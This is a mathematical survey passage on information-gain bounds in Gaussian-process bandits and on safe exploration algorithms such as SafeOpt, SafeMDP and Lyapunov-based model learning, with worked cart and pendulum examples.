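The dependence on N cannot be improved. Carpentier and colleagues cite a lower bound by Li, Wang and Zhou, who found sequences with a single input coordinate for which the sum grows like √(N ln N), matching the upper bound. One such sequence starts with short inputs and lengthens them so that each adds the same small percentage to V. All the standard deviations are then nearly equal, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is nearly an equality. If an agent repeats one input instead, the sum grows only like √N.

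Other versions cover large initial uncertainty. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) generalises the lemma with a bound that shows explicitly how the total depends on V_0, even when V_0 is almost zero.

One can also count uncertain measurements instead of adding up variances. Suppose that M of the measurements fall on inputs where σ is at least ε. Discard all the others. With fewer data, the variances at the remaining M inputs can only be larger, so each of them still contributes at least ½ ln(1 + ε²/σ_w²) to the information. Together they can contribute no more than γ_M, and therefore

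M ≤ 2γ_M / ln(1 + ε²/σ_w²).

The inequality no longer contains the total number N. If γ_M grows more slowly than M, an agent that runs forever encounters uncertainty above ε only finitely many times. For linear functions, *Norm-Agnostic Linear Bandits* (2022) solves this inequality for the case where σ exceeds the noise σ_w. For the simpler cart, its formula gives at most 28 such measurements, however many episodes the agent runs.

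### How fast the maximum information gain grows

The result now depends on γ_N, which a computer can bound for a given kernel and a finite set of candidate inputs. Finding the N most informative inputs exactly is NP-hard, but a further measurement adds less information the more data the agent already has. Srinivas and colleagues explain that an agent that always measures where σ is largest therefore collects at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the maximum information. Since σ does not depend on the observed values, the computer can simulate this agent without any real data. Dividing the information the simulated agent collects by 1 − 1/e (multiplying it by about 1.58) gives an upper bound on γ_N.

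Theorems need a formula in N, and this comes from the kernel's eigenvalues. Mercer's theorem writes the kernel as a sum

k(z, z′) = Σ λ_i φ_i(z) φ_i(z′)

with fixed functions φ_i and eigenvalues λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … that shrink towards zero. A function drawn from the GP is a random mixture of the φ_i, and λ_i is the variance that φ_i contributes. For smooth kernels, functions that oscillate rapidly have tiny eigenvalues, so the agent has little to learn about them.

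Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, split the sum after the first D functions. The first part behaves like a linear kernel with D coordinates. The rest has a variance of at most δ_D at any input, where δ_D is proportional to the sum of the remaining eigenvalues. Applying ln(1 + u) ≤ u to the rest gives

γ_N ≤ (D/2)·ln(1 + σ_0²N/(Dσ_w²)) + N·δ_D/(2σ_w²).

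The bound holds for every D, so one can choose D to minimize it. A larger D increases the linear part but shrinks the remainder.

For a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν and m input coordinates, λ_i falls like i^(−(2ν+m)/m), and δ_D falls like D^(−2ν/m). Ignoring logarithms, the two parts of the bound are equal when D = N·D^(−2ν/m), which gives D = N^(m/(2ν+m)). The information gain grows at the same rate, up to a logarithmic factor. For the squared-exponential kernel, the eigenvalues fall roughly like exp(−i^(1/m)), so about (ln N)^m functions are enough to make the remainder negligible, and each contributes information of order ln N.

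Srinivas and colleagues had also used eigenvalues, but on finite grids of inputs that had to become finer as N grew. For Matérn kernels, this led to a bound that grows much faster with N. The table compares their bounds with those of Vakili and colleagues, leaving out constants.

| Kernel | Bound from 2009 | Bound from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | m·ln N | – |
| Squared-exponential | (ln N)^(m+1) | (ln N)^(m+1) |
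| Matérn, smoothness ν | N^(m(m+1)/(2ν+m(m+1)))·ln N | N^(m/(2ν+m))·(ln N)^(2ν/(2ν+m)) |

For the cart, with m = 5 and ν = 5/2, the exponent of N drops from 0.86 to 0.5. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the average standard deviation then falls like N^(−1/4) instead of N^(−1/14). To halve the bound, the agent would need 16 times as many measurements instead of about 16,000 times as many.

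The exponent m/(2ν+m) increases with the number of coordinates m and decreases with the smoothness ν. The power of γ_N in a safety theorem determines how smooth the kernel must be for that theorem.

The squared-exponential rate contains no power of N, so it eventually grows more slowly than the Matérn rate. For the cart, however, it is (ln N)^6, which with a constant of 1 exceeds N until N reaches about 24 million. The numerical bound from the simulated agent is therefore more useful for an agent with a few thousand measurements.

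### A gap in the proof for smooth kernels

Vakili and colleagues assume that the functions φ_i share a common bound, because otherwise δ_D would not bound the remaining variance at every input. In *Maximum effective dimension and information gain*, Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov (2026) say they know of nobody who has verified this assumption for the Matérn or squared-exponential kernel. The work that Vakili and colleagues cite for it covers the eigenfunctions of a different operator on a larger domain. The assumption fails for some smooth kernels, whose eigenfunctions have no common bound.

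The rates are nevertheless correct. Iwazaki derived a bound for Matérn kernels with ν > 1/2 without the assumption, by working on a sphere and transferring the result to ordinary bounded domains. The bound has the same exponent, m/(2ν+m), but an additional logarithmic factor. Janz and colleagues then removed all logarithmic factors from the Matérn bound and proved matching lower bounds for both kernels, so the sharp rates are N^(m/(2ν+m)) for Matérn kernels and (ln N)^(m+1)/(ln ln N)^m for the squared-exponential kernel.

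For Matérn kernels, their proof replaces the eigenfunctions with a grid. Suppose the agent knew the function exactly at about M^m grid points, with M + 1 along each axis. The variance left between the points would then be at most of order M^(−2ν). The function therefore consists of a part that M^m numbers determine and a small remainder. This bounds the effective dimension, which is roughly the number of features of the function that N noisy measurements can distinguish from noise, by a constant times

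M^m + (N/σ_w²)·M^(−2ν).

The two terms are equal when M = (N/σ_w²)^(1/(2ν+m)), and the effective dimension is then of order (N/σ_w²)^(m/(2ν+m)). The information gain is exactly an integral of the effective dimension over all noise levels above the actual one. For Matérn kernels, this integral grows at the same rate as the effective dimension, so no logarithm appears.

These bounds depend on N and σ_w² only through the ratio N/σ_w², so cutting the sensors' noise variance to a tenth raises the limit on the information gain as much as taking ten times as many measurements.

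### Why the inputs must stay in a bounded region

All of these rates assume that the inputs come from a bounded region. If the agent could go arbitrarily far, it could make every measurement at an input unrelated to all earlier ones, as in the second column of the example with 100 measurements. Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, note that for squared-exponential and Matérn kernels with k(z, z) = 1 the maximum information gain then approaches

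(N/2)·ln(1 + 1/σ_w²).

This grows in proportion to N, and the lemma's bound on the average standard deviation stays at its initial value.

The problem arises in dynamical systems because Gaussian noise can in principle push the state anywhere. Flynn and colleagues solve it for dynamics drawn from a GP by showing that, with high probability, every state the agent visits lies in a ball whose radius grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. It is then enough to compute the information gain for inputs in that ball.

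### Where the uncertainty remains

The lemma bounds the sum of the variances at the inputs the agent measured, but it does not bound σ at any other input. If the simpler cart stays at p = 0.3 with its motor off for 1,000 measurements, the variances there add up to only about 0.16, while σ for a full push remains at 1. The average uncertainty along the agent's own path is therefore a poor measure of how well it has learned the system.

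The lemma also does not determine when large uncertainty occurs. If the cart makes its first full push at measurement 1,001, the standard deviation at that measurement is 1, even after a thousand uneventful steps. The bound on the average only guarantees that at least one of the N measurements had a standard deviation no larger than √(C·γ_N/N), and that measurement may not be the last.

The total can also be much smaller than C·γ_N if the agent keeps to a small region. In a simulation by Iwazaki with one input coordinate and a Matérn kernel, the agent always measured where the upper edge of the confidence band was highest. Its inputs soon gathered around the function's maximum. From about the 30th measurement on, the information it collected grew about as slowly as if it had kept measuring a single point.

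Iwazaki used this behaviour to prove better regret bounds for functions drawn at random from the GP. He does not expect the method to improve the worst case for a fixed function, which is the setting of the safety theorems. An agent trying to enlarge its safe set also has reason to spread out its measurements, so γ_N is a more realistic limit for it.

The lemma further assumes that σ is updated after every measurement. An agent that updates its model only between episodes needs a modified version.

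The choice of inputs can turn the bound on the total into a bound on σ everywhere. If the agent always measures where σ is largest, then σ_{t−1}(z_t) is at least as large as σ at every other input at that moment. Since variances never rise, it is also at least as large as any σ that remains after the N-th measurement. The largest remaining σ is therefore no larger than the average over the N measurements, and for every input z

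σ_N(z) ≤ √(C·γ_N/N).

A safe agent can't apply this rule to all inputs, because it can only measure inputs it has already certified as safe. If it applies the rule within a fixed safe set, the same bound holds for every input in that set.

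## How does the lemma bound safe exploration one measurement at a time?

If an agent always measures where σ is largest within a fixed safe set, the lemma bounds σ at every input in that set. But the agent also has to enlarge the set. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) does both with an algorithm called SafeOpt. The problem it solves has no dynamics. The agent picks an input x from a finite list and observes f(x) plus noise. It looks for the input with the largest f(x), and every input it tries must satisfy f(x) ≥ h for a known threshold h.

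For example, x could be the motor strength of a cart controller and f(x) its score, so that one measurement is a whole run. SafeOpt uses the same function for performance and safety, which often doesn't suit robots, because a forceful controller may follow its target closely on average and still overshoot. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore extends SafeOpt to several safety functions separate from the performance function, and uses the extended algorithm to tune a quadrotor's controller.

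### How the safe set grows

The agent starts with a seed S_0 of safe settings and a Lipschitz constant L, which means that f differs by at most L‖x − x′‖ between any two settings x and x′. Its confidence band at x runs from l_t(x) to u_t(x). The agent intersects each new band with the earlier ones, so the lower limit never falls and the upper limit never rises. It adds a setting x′ to its safe set S_t if some x that is already in the set satisfies

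l_t(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ h.

If the bands contain f, then f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ l_t(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ h, so x′ is safe.

Within the safe set, only two groups of settings are worth measuring. Maximisers are settings that could still be the best, because their upper limit is at least as high as every lower limit in the set. Expanders are settings whose measurement could still certify a new setting as safe, because u_t(x) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ h for some x′ outside the set. SafeOpt measures the maximiser or expander with the widest band.

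Suppose the motor strength can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, with L = 2, h = 0 and a seed of 0.2. The score can drop by up to 0.4 between neighbouring strengths, so the agent may try a strength of 0 or 0.4 only once f(0.2) is known to be at least 0.4. The true value of f(0.2) is 0.5. Let k(x, x) = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, and hold β at 3 and the prediction at 0.5 to keep the arithmetic simple.

After one measurement, the band runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The lower limit is too low to certify a neighbour, but the upper limit is above 0.4, so the seed is an expander and the agent measures it again. After nine measurements, the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and the agent adds the strengths 0 and 0.4 to the safe set.

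With L = 3, a neighbour would require a score of 0.6, and the agent could never leave the seed. But if L is too small, the agent may certify unsafe settings.

### Where the expansion ends

Because of the noise, the agent only ever knows f up to some error ε. Sui and colleagues define the settings that such an agent can certify in one step from a set S as

R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x′ : f(x) − ε − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ h for some x in S }.

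Applying R_ε repeatedly to the seed S_0 until it adds nothing new gives the reachable safe set R̄_ε(S_0). An agent that knows f only to accuracy ε and extends safety through L can't certify any setting outside this set as safe. SafeOpt therefore searches for the best setting in R̄_ε(S_0), rather than the best safe setting overall.

| Motor strength | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
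| True score | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Reachable with ε = 0.1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reachable with ε = 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

With ε = 0.1, the expansion stops at strength 0.6, because 0.45 − 0.1 is less than the required 0.4. With exact knowledge, the expansion goes one step further. Strength 1 is safe and has the highest score, but the expansion can't reach it because the setting before it scores too low to certify it. The target for ε = 0.1 is therefore the score of 0.55 at strength 0.4.

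### Why the agent either expands the set or finishes

Suppose the safe set stays the same from measurement t_0 to measurement t. During this time the bands only shrink, so settings can stop being maximisers or expanders, but no new ones appear. The width w_s(x_s) of the widest band among them therefore never increases. It is at most 2β_s·σ_{s−1}(x_s), so the lemma, with its constant C, gives

(t − t_0)·w_t(x_t)² ≤ Σ w_s(x_s)² ≤ 4C·β_t²·γ_t,

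where s runs from t_0 + 1 to t. Hence w_t(x_t) ≤ √(4C·β_t²·γ_t/(t − t_0)). As long as β_t²γ_t grows more slowly than t, all the relevant bands are narrower than ε after finitely many measurements.

Suppose the bands are that narrow but part of R̄_ε(S_0) is still missing from S_t. Then applying R_ε to S_t must add something, since otherwise applying it repeatedly from the seed could never lead outside S_t. So there is a setting x in S_t and a setting x′ outside it with f(x) − ε − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ h. Since u_t(x) ≥ f(x), x is an expander, so its band is at most ε wide. Its lower limit is therefore at least f(x) − ε, which is enough to certify x′, and the safe set grows at the next step.

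If nothing is missing, the agent can stop exploring. The maximisers' confidence bands are also at most ε wide, so the setting with the highest lower confidence limit scores within ε of the best setting in R̄_ε(S_0).

In the example, nine measurements were enough because the true score was in the middle of the band. If the true score were at the top, the band would have to shrink to a width of 0.1 before the set could grow, which would take 36 measurements.

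### How many measurements this takes

Each expansion adds at least one setting, and the safe set never grows beyond R̄_0(S_0) if the bands contain f. This limits the number of expansions. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the agent tries is safe, and that the setting with the highest lower limit is within ε of the target from measurement t* on. Here t* is the smallest number with

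t* / (β²γ) ≥ C_1·(|R̄_0(S_0)| + 1)/ε², where C_1 = 8/ln(1 + 1/σ_w²),

with β and γ taken at t*. They use the large 2010 confidence width, but the argument works with any calibrated width.

For six motor strengths that the kernel treats as unrelated, and with β still at 3, this formula gives about 440,000 measurements. But 36 measurements at each of the five strengths in R̄_0(S_0), or 180 in total, are always enough.

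Much of the gap arises because the proof applies the bound on the total uncertainty afresh after each expansion, although the lemma limits the total over the whole run. Every measurement with a band wider than ε uses up part of that total. After any other measurement, the set expands or the agent is done. The number of measurements is therefore at most

C_1·β²γ/ε² + |R̄_0(S_0)| + 1.

The size of the reachable set now adds to the bound instead of multiplying it, and the result falls to about 65,000. Counting uncertain measurements directly, without the constant C, lowers it to about 2,300.

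Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions, with 100 seeds for each. They compared it with an agent that always tries the certified setting with the highest upper limit. The greedier agent had higher average regret because it sometimes ignored low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set and got stuck. Both agents rarely tried unsafe settings.

The difference was smaller on real data. In a test with recorded muscle responses to electrical stimulation in rats with spinal cord injuries, the two agents obtained very similar average responses. An optimiser without safety constraints soon chose stimulations below the threshold.

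An agent can also certify a setting directly when the lower limit there is above h, which makes the agent less sensitive to L. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) describes a method that picks informative safe settings from the GP alone, without a Lipschitz constant or a finite list of settings.

### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can jump from any certified setting to any other, but a robot has to travel between places and may get trapped on the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) considers a system with finitely many states. The agent knows where each action leads but not the safety value of each state, and it must visit only states where that value is at least h.

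The SafeMDP algorithm applies the Lipschitz rule and adds two requirements. The agent must be able to reach the new state from the current safe set in one action, and it must be able to return through certified states. If a rover can drive safely into a crater but can't climb out, the crater floor stays outside the safe set.

The reachable safe set now contains only states that also meet these two requirements, and the proof follows SafeOpt's. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent visits only safe states. After at most t* measurements, its safe set contains all of R̄_ε(S_0) and nothing outside R̄_0(S_0). The condition for t* is almost the same as before, with |R̄_0(S_0)| in place of |R̄_0(S_0)| + 1. However, t* counts only measurements, and the agent may have to cross the entire safe set to make one.

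Turchetta and colleagues simulated a rover on elevation data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. When the agent instead measured the most uncertain safe move, whether or not doing so could expand the safe set, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area. Without the return requirement, it soon got stuck. They tuned the kernel for this terrain and used a fixed confidence width, intended to keep the rover safe in each iteration considered separately, not in all of them together.

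A real rover can skid, so an action may have several outcomes. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) requires that every possible outcome stay within the certified states and that the agent eventually get back with probability 1. In 80 simulated trials, the intended move succeeded only 35% of the time. The agent always reached its goal safely, while an earlier method that ignores this randomness broke the safety limit in 65% of the trials.

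The agent must still know the probability of each outcome in advance. For continuous states with Gaussian noise, Shinde and colleagues also drop the guarantee of return. In that setting, 6.8% of 425 runs were unsafe.

### Learning the dynamics inside a region of attraction

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017), an agent learns a system's dynamics f*. Noise affects the agent's measurements but not the system's motion. The agent starts with a rough model of the system and uses a GP to learn the model's error. Safety means that the system can always return to a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright.

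A region of attraction of a policy is a set of states from which the system converges to the target without leaving the set. Control engineers find one using a Lyapunov function v(s), which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like height in a bowl. If the policy lowers v at every step from every state with 0 < v(s) ≤ c, then the states with v(s) ≤ c form a region of attraction.

The agent doesn't know the next state exactly, so it checks that v falls for every next state in its confidence band. In a system with a single coordinate p and v = p², v is 0.16 at p = 0.4. The check succeeds if the next position lies between 0.30 and 0.36, because v falls to at most 0.13, but it fails if the next position could be 0.42, where v is higher than 0.16.

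The agent runs this check on a grid of states and requires a somewhat larger drop in v to cover the states between grid points. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the region it certifies always lies inside the true one. As the bands shrink, the agent can choose a new policy with a larger certified region.

To collect data, the agent may also deviate from its policy for one step, provided that every plausible next state is in the certified region, from which the policy can bring the system back. If the region extends to |p| = 0.4, the agent may push the system from 0.3 to somewhere between 0.32 and 0.38, even though this raises v. Among the state–action pairs it may try, it measures the one where v after the step is most uncertain.

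The rest of the argument again follows SafeOpt. For a system with d_x state coordinates, the number of measurements n* must satisfy

n* / (β²γ) ≥ C_1·d_x·L_v²·(|R̄_0(S_0)| + 1)/ε²,

where L_v is the Lipschitz constant of v and R̄_0(S_0) now contains state–action pairs. The theorem in the paper has L_v² in the denominator, but the bound on the width in its proof puts it in the numerator. This makes sense, because the steeper v is, the more an error in the predicted state changes v, and the more data the agent needs.

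In a simulated test, the agent learned to balance a pendulum with a motor too weak to keep it from falling once it tilted past a certain angle. The agent's initial model underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown, the controller performed much better, and the pendulum had never fallen. The tested algorithm updates its policy by gradient descent and isn't guaranteed to explore completely. Berkenkamp and colleagues also fixed β at 2, which they describe as protecting each state separately rather than all states together.

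### Choosing a measurement is not running an episode

All these proofs require the agent to measure where the relevant band is widest. SafeMDP can do this because it has a known path to every state in its safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues concede that their 2017 measurement rule implicitly assumes that the agent can reach every state in the certified region.

An agent that works in episodes doesn't have this freedom. For the cart, the widest band might be at position 0.3 with a velocity of −1 and the pole 20 degrees from hanging straight down. The agent can't start in this state, so it has to find a policy that reaches it, using a model it is still learning. Such a policy may not exist. If noise also disturbs the motion, even a good policy will usually miss the exact state.

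The agent can choose only a policy, which then produces T measurements at inputs that depend on the unknown dynamics and the noise. The bands may therefore remain wide at inputs the agent needs for further expansion.

The grid's size is another obstacle. With 20 values for each of the cart's four state coordinates and for its push, the grid has 3.2 million state–action pairs, and the bound for n* may contain a factor of that size.

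SafeOpt can handle episodes by treating each one as a single measurement, as Berkenkamp and colleagues do in their 2016 work on controller tuning. The setting x is then the list of policy parameters, and the safety function is the budget d minus the policy's expected cost. After each reset the agent can run any certified policy, so it can again measure wherever the band is widest.

But it uses only a few noisy totals from each episode, not the T observed transitions. The GP's input dimension m is now the number of policy parameters. If these vary continuously and the kernel is Matérn with smoothness 5/2, β²γ grows more slowly than the number of episodes only for policies with fewer than five parameters, at least with the standard confidence width. The neural network that balanced the pendulum has more than 1,000 parameters. A GP for the pendulum's dynamics needs only three inputs, however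 many parameters the policy has.

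## What changes when data arrive in whole episodes?

An agent that learns the dynamics can use all T transitions of an episode, but it updates its model only after the reset. It has to certify a whole policy before running it, so its uncertainty at every step of episode n is σ_{n−1}, computed from the first n − 1 episodes. Write z_{n,t} for the input at step t of episode n. The theorems then need a bound on the sum of these frozen variances,

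S_N = Σ Σ σ²_{n−1}(z_{n,t}), with n running from 1 to N and t from 0 to T − 1.

The information-gain lemma doesn't provide this bound, because it applies to variances computed just before each measurement. Suppose an episode of T = 10 steps visits the same input ten times, with σ_0² = 1 and σ_w² = 0.1. If the agent updated its model after every step, the ten variances would add up to about 1.3, within the lemma's limit of about 1.9. But the frozen model has a variance of 1 at all ten visits, so S_1 = 10.

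In the next episode, the variance at this input is only 0.01, so ten more visits add 0.1 to the sum. But an agent that reaches a new region in every episode keeps repeating the overcount.

### Counting only the most uncertain step

Let z_n* be the input in episode n at which σ_{n−1} is largest. The episode's T frozen variances then add up to at most T·σ²_{n−1}(z_n*).

Now imagine an agent that measures only z_1*, …, z_N*, one input per episode. It has fewer data than the real agent, so its variance at z_n* just before measuring there is at least σ²_{n−1}(z_n*). The one-step lemma applies to this imaginary agent and limits the sum of its variances to C·γ_N. Hence

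S_N ≤ T·C·γ_N.

This worst-step bound holds for one state coordinate. If d_x coordinates share a kernel, the right-hand side is multiplied by d_x. The factor T is unavoidable in general, because if every episode visited one new input T times, and that input were unrelated to all earlier ones, both sides would equal NTσ_0².

*Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) gives a weaker bound, proportional to T·γ_{NT} instead of T·γ_N, leaving aside the number of coordinates. It groups the measurements by their position in the episode, with all first steps in one group, all second steps in the next, and so on. It then bounds the information in each of the T groups by the information in the entire data set. Each group contains only one measurement per episode, so bounding its information by γ_N gives the sharper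 result.

*Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) uses this lemma for an agent that explores only to learn the dynamics. The paper also uses the symbol γ_N, but defines it as a maximum over N data sets of up to T points each, which is γ_{NT} in the notation used here.

### Treating the episode as one large measurement

The worst-step bound counts the information from only one of the T measurements in an episode. *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) counts the information from all T.

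Let A_n be the T × T matrix of posterior covariances between the inputs of episode n, computed from the first n − 1 episodes and divided by σ_w². Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is

u_n = Σ σ²_{n−1}(z_{n,t})/σ_w², with t running from 0 to T − 1.

By the chain rule, applied to whole episodes, episode n yields ½ ln det(I + A_n) of information. The eigenvalues a_1, …, a_T of A_n are never negative. Multiplying out the determinant (1 + a_1)(1 + a_2)⋯(1 + a_T) gives 1 + a_1 + … + a_T plus further terms that are also never negative. The sum of the eigenvalues is the trace, so

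ln det(I + A_n) ≥ ln(1 + u_n).

Summing over episodes gives ½ Σ ln(1 + u_n) ≤ γ_{NT}. Between 0 and 1, the concave function ln(1 + u) lies above the straight line u·ln 2, and beyond 1 it stays above ln 2. Therefore

Σ min(u_n, 1) ≤ (2/ln 2)·γ_{NT} ≈ 2.9·γ_{NT}.

Kakade and colleagues define information gain without the factor ½. Converted to the definition used here, their bound has a constant of 4 instead of 2.9. The last line of their printed proof is missing a factor of 2, but the lemma is correct.

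In this whole-episode bound, even an extremely uncertain episode contributes at most 1. The cap is acceptable because the error in a policy's predicted cost is limited, however poor the model is. Kakade and colleagues first cap the contribution of each step and then transfer the cap to the episode, which introduces a factor of max{4β_n², T}. For the simpler cart after 100 episodes, β_n is 7.9 and 4β_n² is about 250, so a horizon of T = 100 does not increase this factor.

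Without the cap, u_n can be as large as Tσ_0²/σ_w², and the same argument gives

S_N ≤ [2Tσ_0² / ln(1 + Tσ_0²/σ_w²)]·γ_{NT}.

The following table applies the bounds to an agent that visits the same input at every step of ten-step episodes. All information gains are for that single input.

| | 1 episode | 10 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of frozen variances S_N | 10 | 10.3 |
| One-step formula, wrongly applied | 1.9 | 2.9 |
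| Worst-step bound | 10 | 19.2 |
| Whole-episode bound without cap | 10 | 15.0 |

The cap matters most in long episodes. An episode is called uncertain if its frozen variances add up to at least σ_w², which means u_n ≥ 1. For the simpler cart, with 100 steps per episode and σ_w = 0.1, the whole-episode bound allows at most 44 uncertain episodes in the first 1,000. The worst-step argument gives a limit of about 2,200, which is useless because it exceeds the number of episodes. This limit is so loose because an uncertain episode may spread its variance thinly over 100 steps, and the worst-step argument includes the information from only one of them.

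Freezing the model makes little difference in the remaining episodes. The largest eigenvalue of A_n is at most u_n, so updating within the episode could reduce a variance by a factor of at most 1 + u_n, which is less than 2.

With a rougher kernel, the better bound depends on whether the cap is allowed. For the cart with five inputs and a Matérn kernel of smoothness 5/2, γ grows roughly like the square root of the number of observations. With T = 100, γ_{NT} is about ten times γ_N, while the worst-step bound has a factor of 100, so the whole-episode bound is smaller if the cap is allowed. Without the cap, the whole-episode bound also multiplies γ_{NT} by a factor of order T/ln T, and the worst-step bound is usually smaller.

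As and colleagues use a factor T and an information gain indexed by episodes, which matches the worst-step bound. They don't prove this step separately, but the argument with the imaginary agent proves it up to a constant factor. Vignola and colleagues' condition that γ_N³ grows more slowly than N is enough for either bound. The information from NT measurements is at most the sum of the information from T groups of N, so γ_{NT} ≤ T·γ_N. For a fixed horizon, the choice of bound therefore affects how many episodes the agent needs, but not whether a finite number is enough.

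### Why the confidence width counts every observation

The confidence width β_n must contain γ_{nT}, even though the worst-step bound contains only γ_N. The agent fits μ_n to all nT transitions, and the noise in each one affects the prediction. The bound on this accumulated noise therefore contains the log-determinant for all nT inputs, which is why γ_{nT} appears in Vignola and colleagues' formula. A designer who inserts a formula for β_n into As and colleagues' theorem also needs γ_{nT}.

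Using the wrong count would give a multiplier of 6.5 instead of 7.4 for the simpler cart after ten episodes. With the Matérn kernel, γ_{nT} is about ten times γ_n, so the band could be about three times too narrow.

Fitting the GP only to the most uncertain step of each episode would not justify the smaller width either. The proof of the confidence width requires the agent to choose each input before it sees the noise there. Whether step t is the most uncertain depends on later states, which depend on the noise at step t, so the noise at the selected steps need not average to zero. Always keeping the first step instead would avoid this problem but discard 99 of every 100 transitions.

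### From actual runs to expected runs

Both episodic bounds concern the inputs the agent visited, but the expected cost J_c averages over all the runs a policy could have produced. Let Y_n = min(u_n, 1), and let E_n be its expected value given everything that happened before episode n. The theorems require a bound on Σ E_n. The agent fixes π_n and σ_{n−1} before the episode starts, so only the starting state and the noise during the episode remain random.

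Σ E_n and Σ Y_n have the same average over all possible histories, and Σ Y_n obeys the whole-episode bound in every history. Kakade and colleagues use this to bound the expected regret. But a guarantee with probability 1 − δ has to hold for nearly every history, and in some histories Σ E_n is much larger than Σ Y_n.

For example, suppose each episode lasts one step and is equally likely to start at an unexplored input with variance 1 or at an input the agent already knows perfectly. About once in 1,000 runs, the first ten episodes all miss the unexplored input. The variances at the visited inputs then add up to 0, but the expected variances add up to 5, which exceeds the one-step lemma's limit of 1.9 for σ_w² = 0.1.

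The gambler from the proof of the confidence width can bound the difference. For y between 0 and 1, e^(−y) is at most 1 − (1 − 1/e)y. A capital of

exp( Σ [ (1 − 1/e)E_n − Y_n ] )

therefore never grows on average, and by Ville's inequality it stays below 1/δ forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Taking logarithms gives

Σ E_n ≤ 1.59·(Σ Y_n + ln(1/δ)).

For 1,000 episodes of the simpler cart and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 45 for the actual runs and about 76 for the expected ones.

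Wagenmaker, Shi and Jamieson (2023), in *Optimal Exploration for Model-Based RL in Nonlinear Systems*, turn Kakade and colleagues' result into a high-probability regret bound. They reuse the whole-episode lemma and also assume a fixed upper limit on the total cost of a run. The theorem of As and colleagues is meant to hold with probability 1 − δ, but their proof goes straight from the expected variances to the information gain. The gambler's argument supplies the missing step here too. When the variances aren't capped, it adds the term Tσ_0²·ln(1/δ) inside the bracket, and this term doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

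### When noise can carry the state anywhere

Gaussian noise can carry the state out of any bounded region. On an unbounded domain, the information gain γ for common kernels grows in proportion to the number of observations, which makes the episodic bounds useless. A proof therefore has to show that the states stay in a bounded region with high probability, or else use a different kernel or a different definition of information gain.

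For a fixed f* with a zero prior model, the norm bound already keeps the states within a bounded range with high probability. A function with norm at most B never exceeds B·σ_0 in absolute value, so each next state is a bounded value plus noise. With B = 2, σ_0 = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, there is at least a 95% probability that all four coordinates of the cart stay between −2.6 and 2.6 after the starting state throughout 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

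This argument works only because the assumption rules out unbounded dynamics. Curi and colleagues point out that not even linear systems have bounded dynamics. The position of a cart coasting along an endless track, for example, grows without limit. They instead use the Lipschitz constant L_f of the dynamics, which limits how much a single step can stretch the distance between two states. The radius of their region grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes, but it contains the factor L_f^T. For L_f = 1.5 and T = 100, this factor is about 4 × 10¹⁷.

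Flynn and colleagues avoid the exponential factor for dynamics drawn from a GP. They use the Borell–TIS inequality, which states that the maximum of a GP rarely exceeds its expected value by much. On a ball of radius R, the expected maximum grows only about as fast as √(ln R). So if the state is in a large ball now, the next state will probably be in a much smaller one, and the same argument applies at every step.

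Suppose, for example, that the dynamics reach at most 3√(ln R) on a ball of radius R and that the noise adds at most 4. From a ball of radius 1,000, the next state lands within 11.9 of the centre, the one after that lands within 8.7, and the radius then settles near 8.4. The actual radius keeps growing slowly, because extreme noise is more likely to occur at some point in a longer experiment.

They apply this to posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one random system from its GP before each episode, plans the best policy for that system and runs it. Averaged over systems drawn from the GP, the cumulative regret after N episodes is at most of order

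T·√(γ·NT),

where γ is the expected information gain from all NT steps, which never grows faster than the maximum information gain. In their comparison, Kakade and colleagues' bound for a fixed f* has γ in place of √γ. For the cart with the Matérn kernel, that bound grows roughly like N and is useless, whereas the bound for posterior sampling grows roughly like N^0.75. The improvement comes from replacing confidence sets with chaining, a technique that controls a random function on finer and finer grids, so that no β_n appears.

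Posterior sampling has no safety constraint. The argument about the radius covers the states that any algorithm visits, so it also applies to a safe agent, but only if the dynamics are a sample from the GP.

Kakade and colleagues allow unbounded states by changing the definition of the information gain. They maximise its expected value over the ways of choosing policies, instead of its value over all lists of inputs. Remote states then matter only to the extent that policies are likely to reach them. An explicit rate still requires a bound on this expected value for the particular system.

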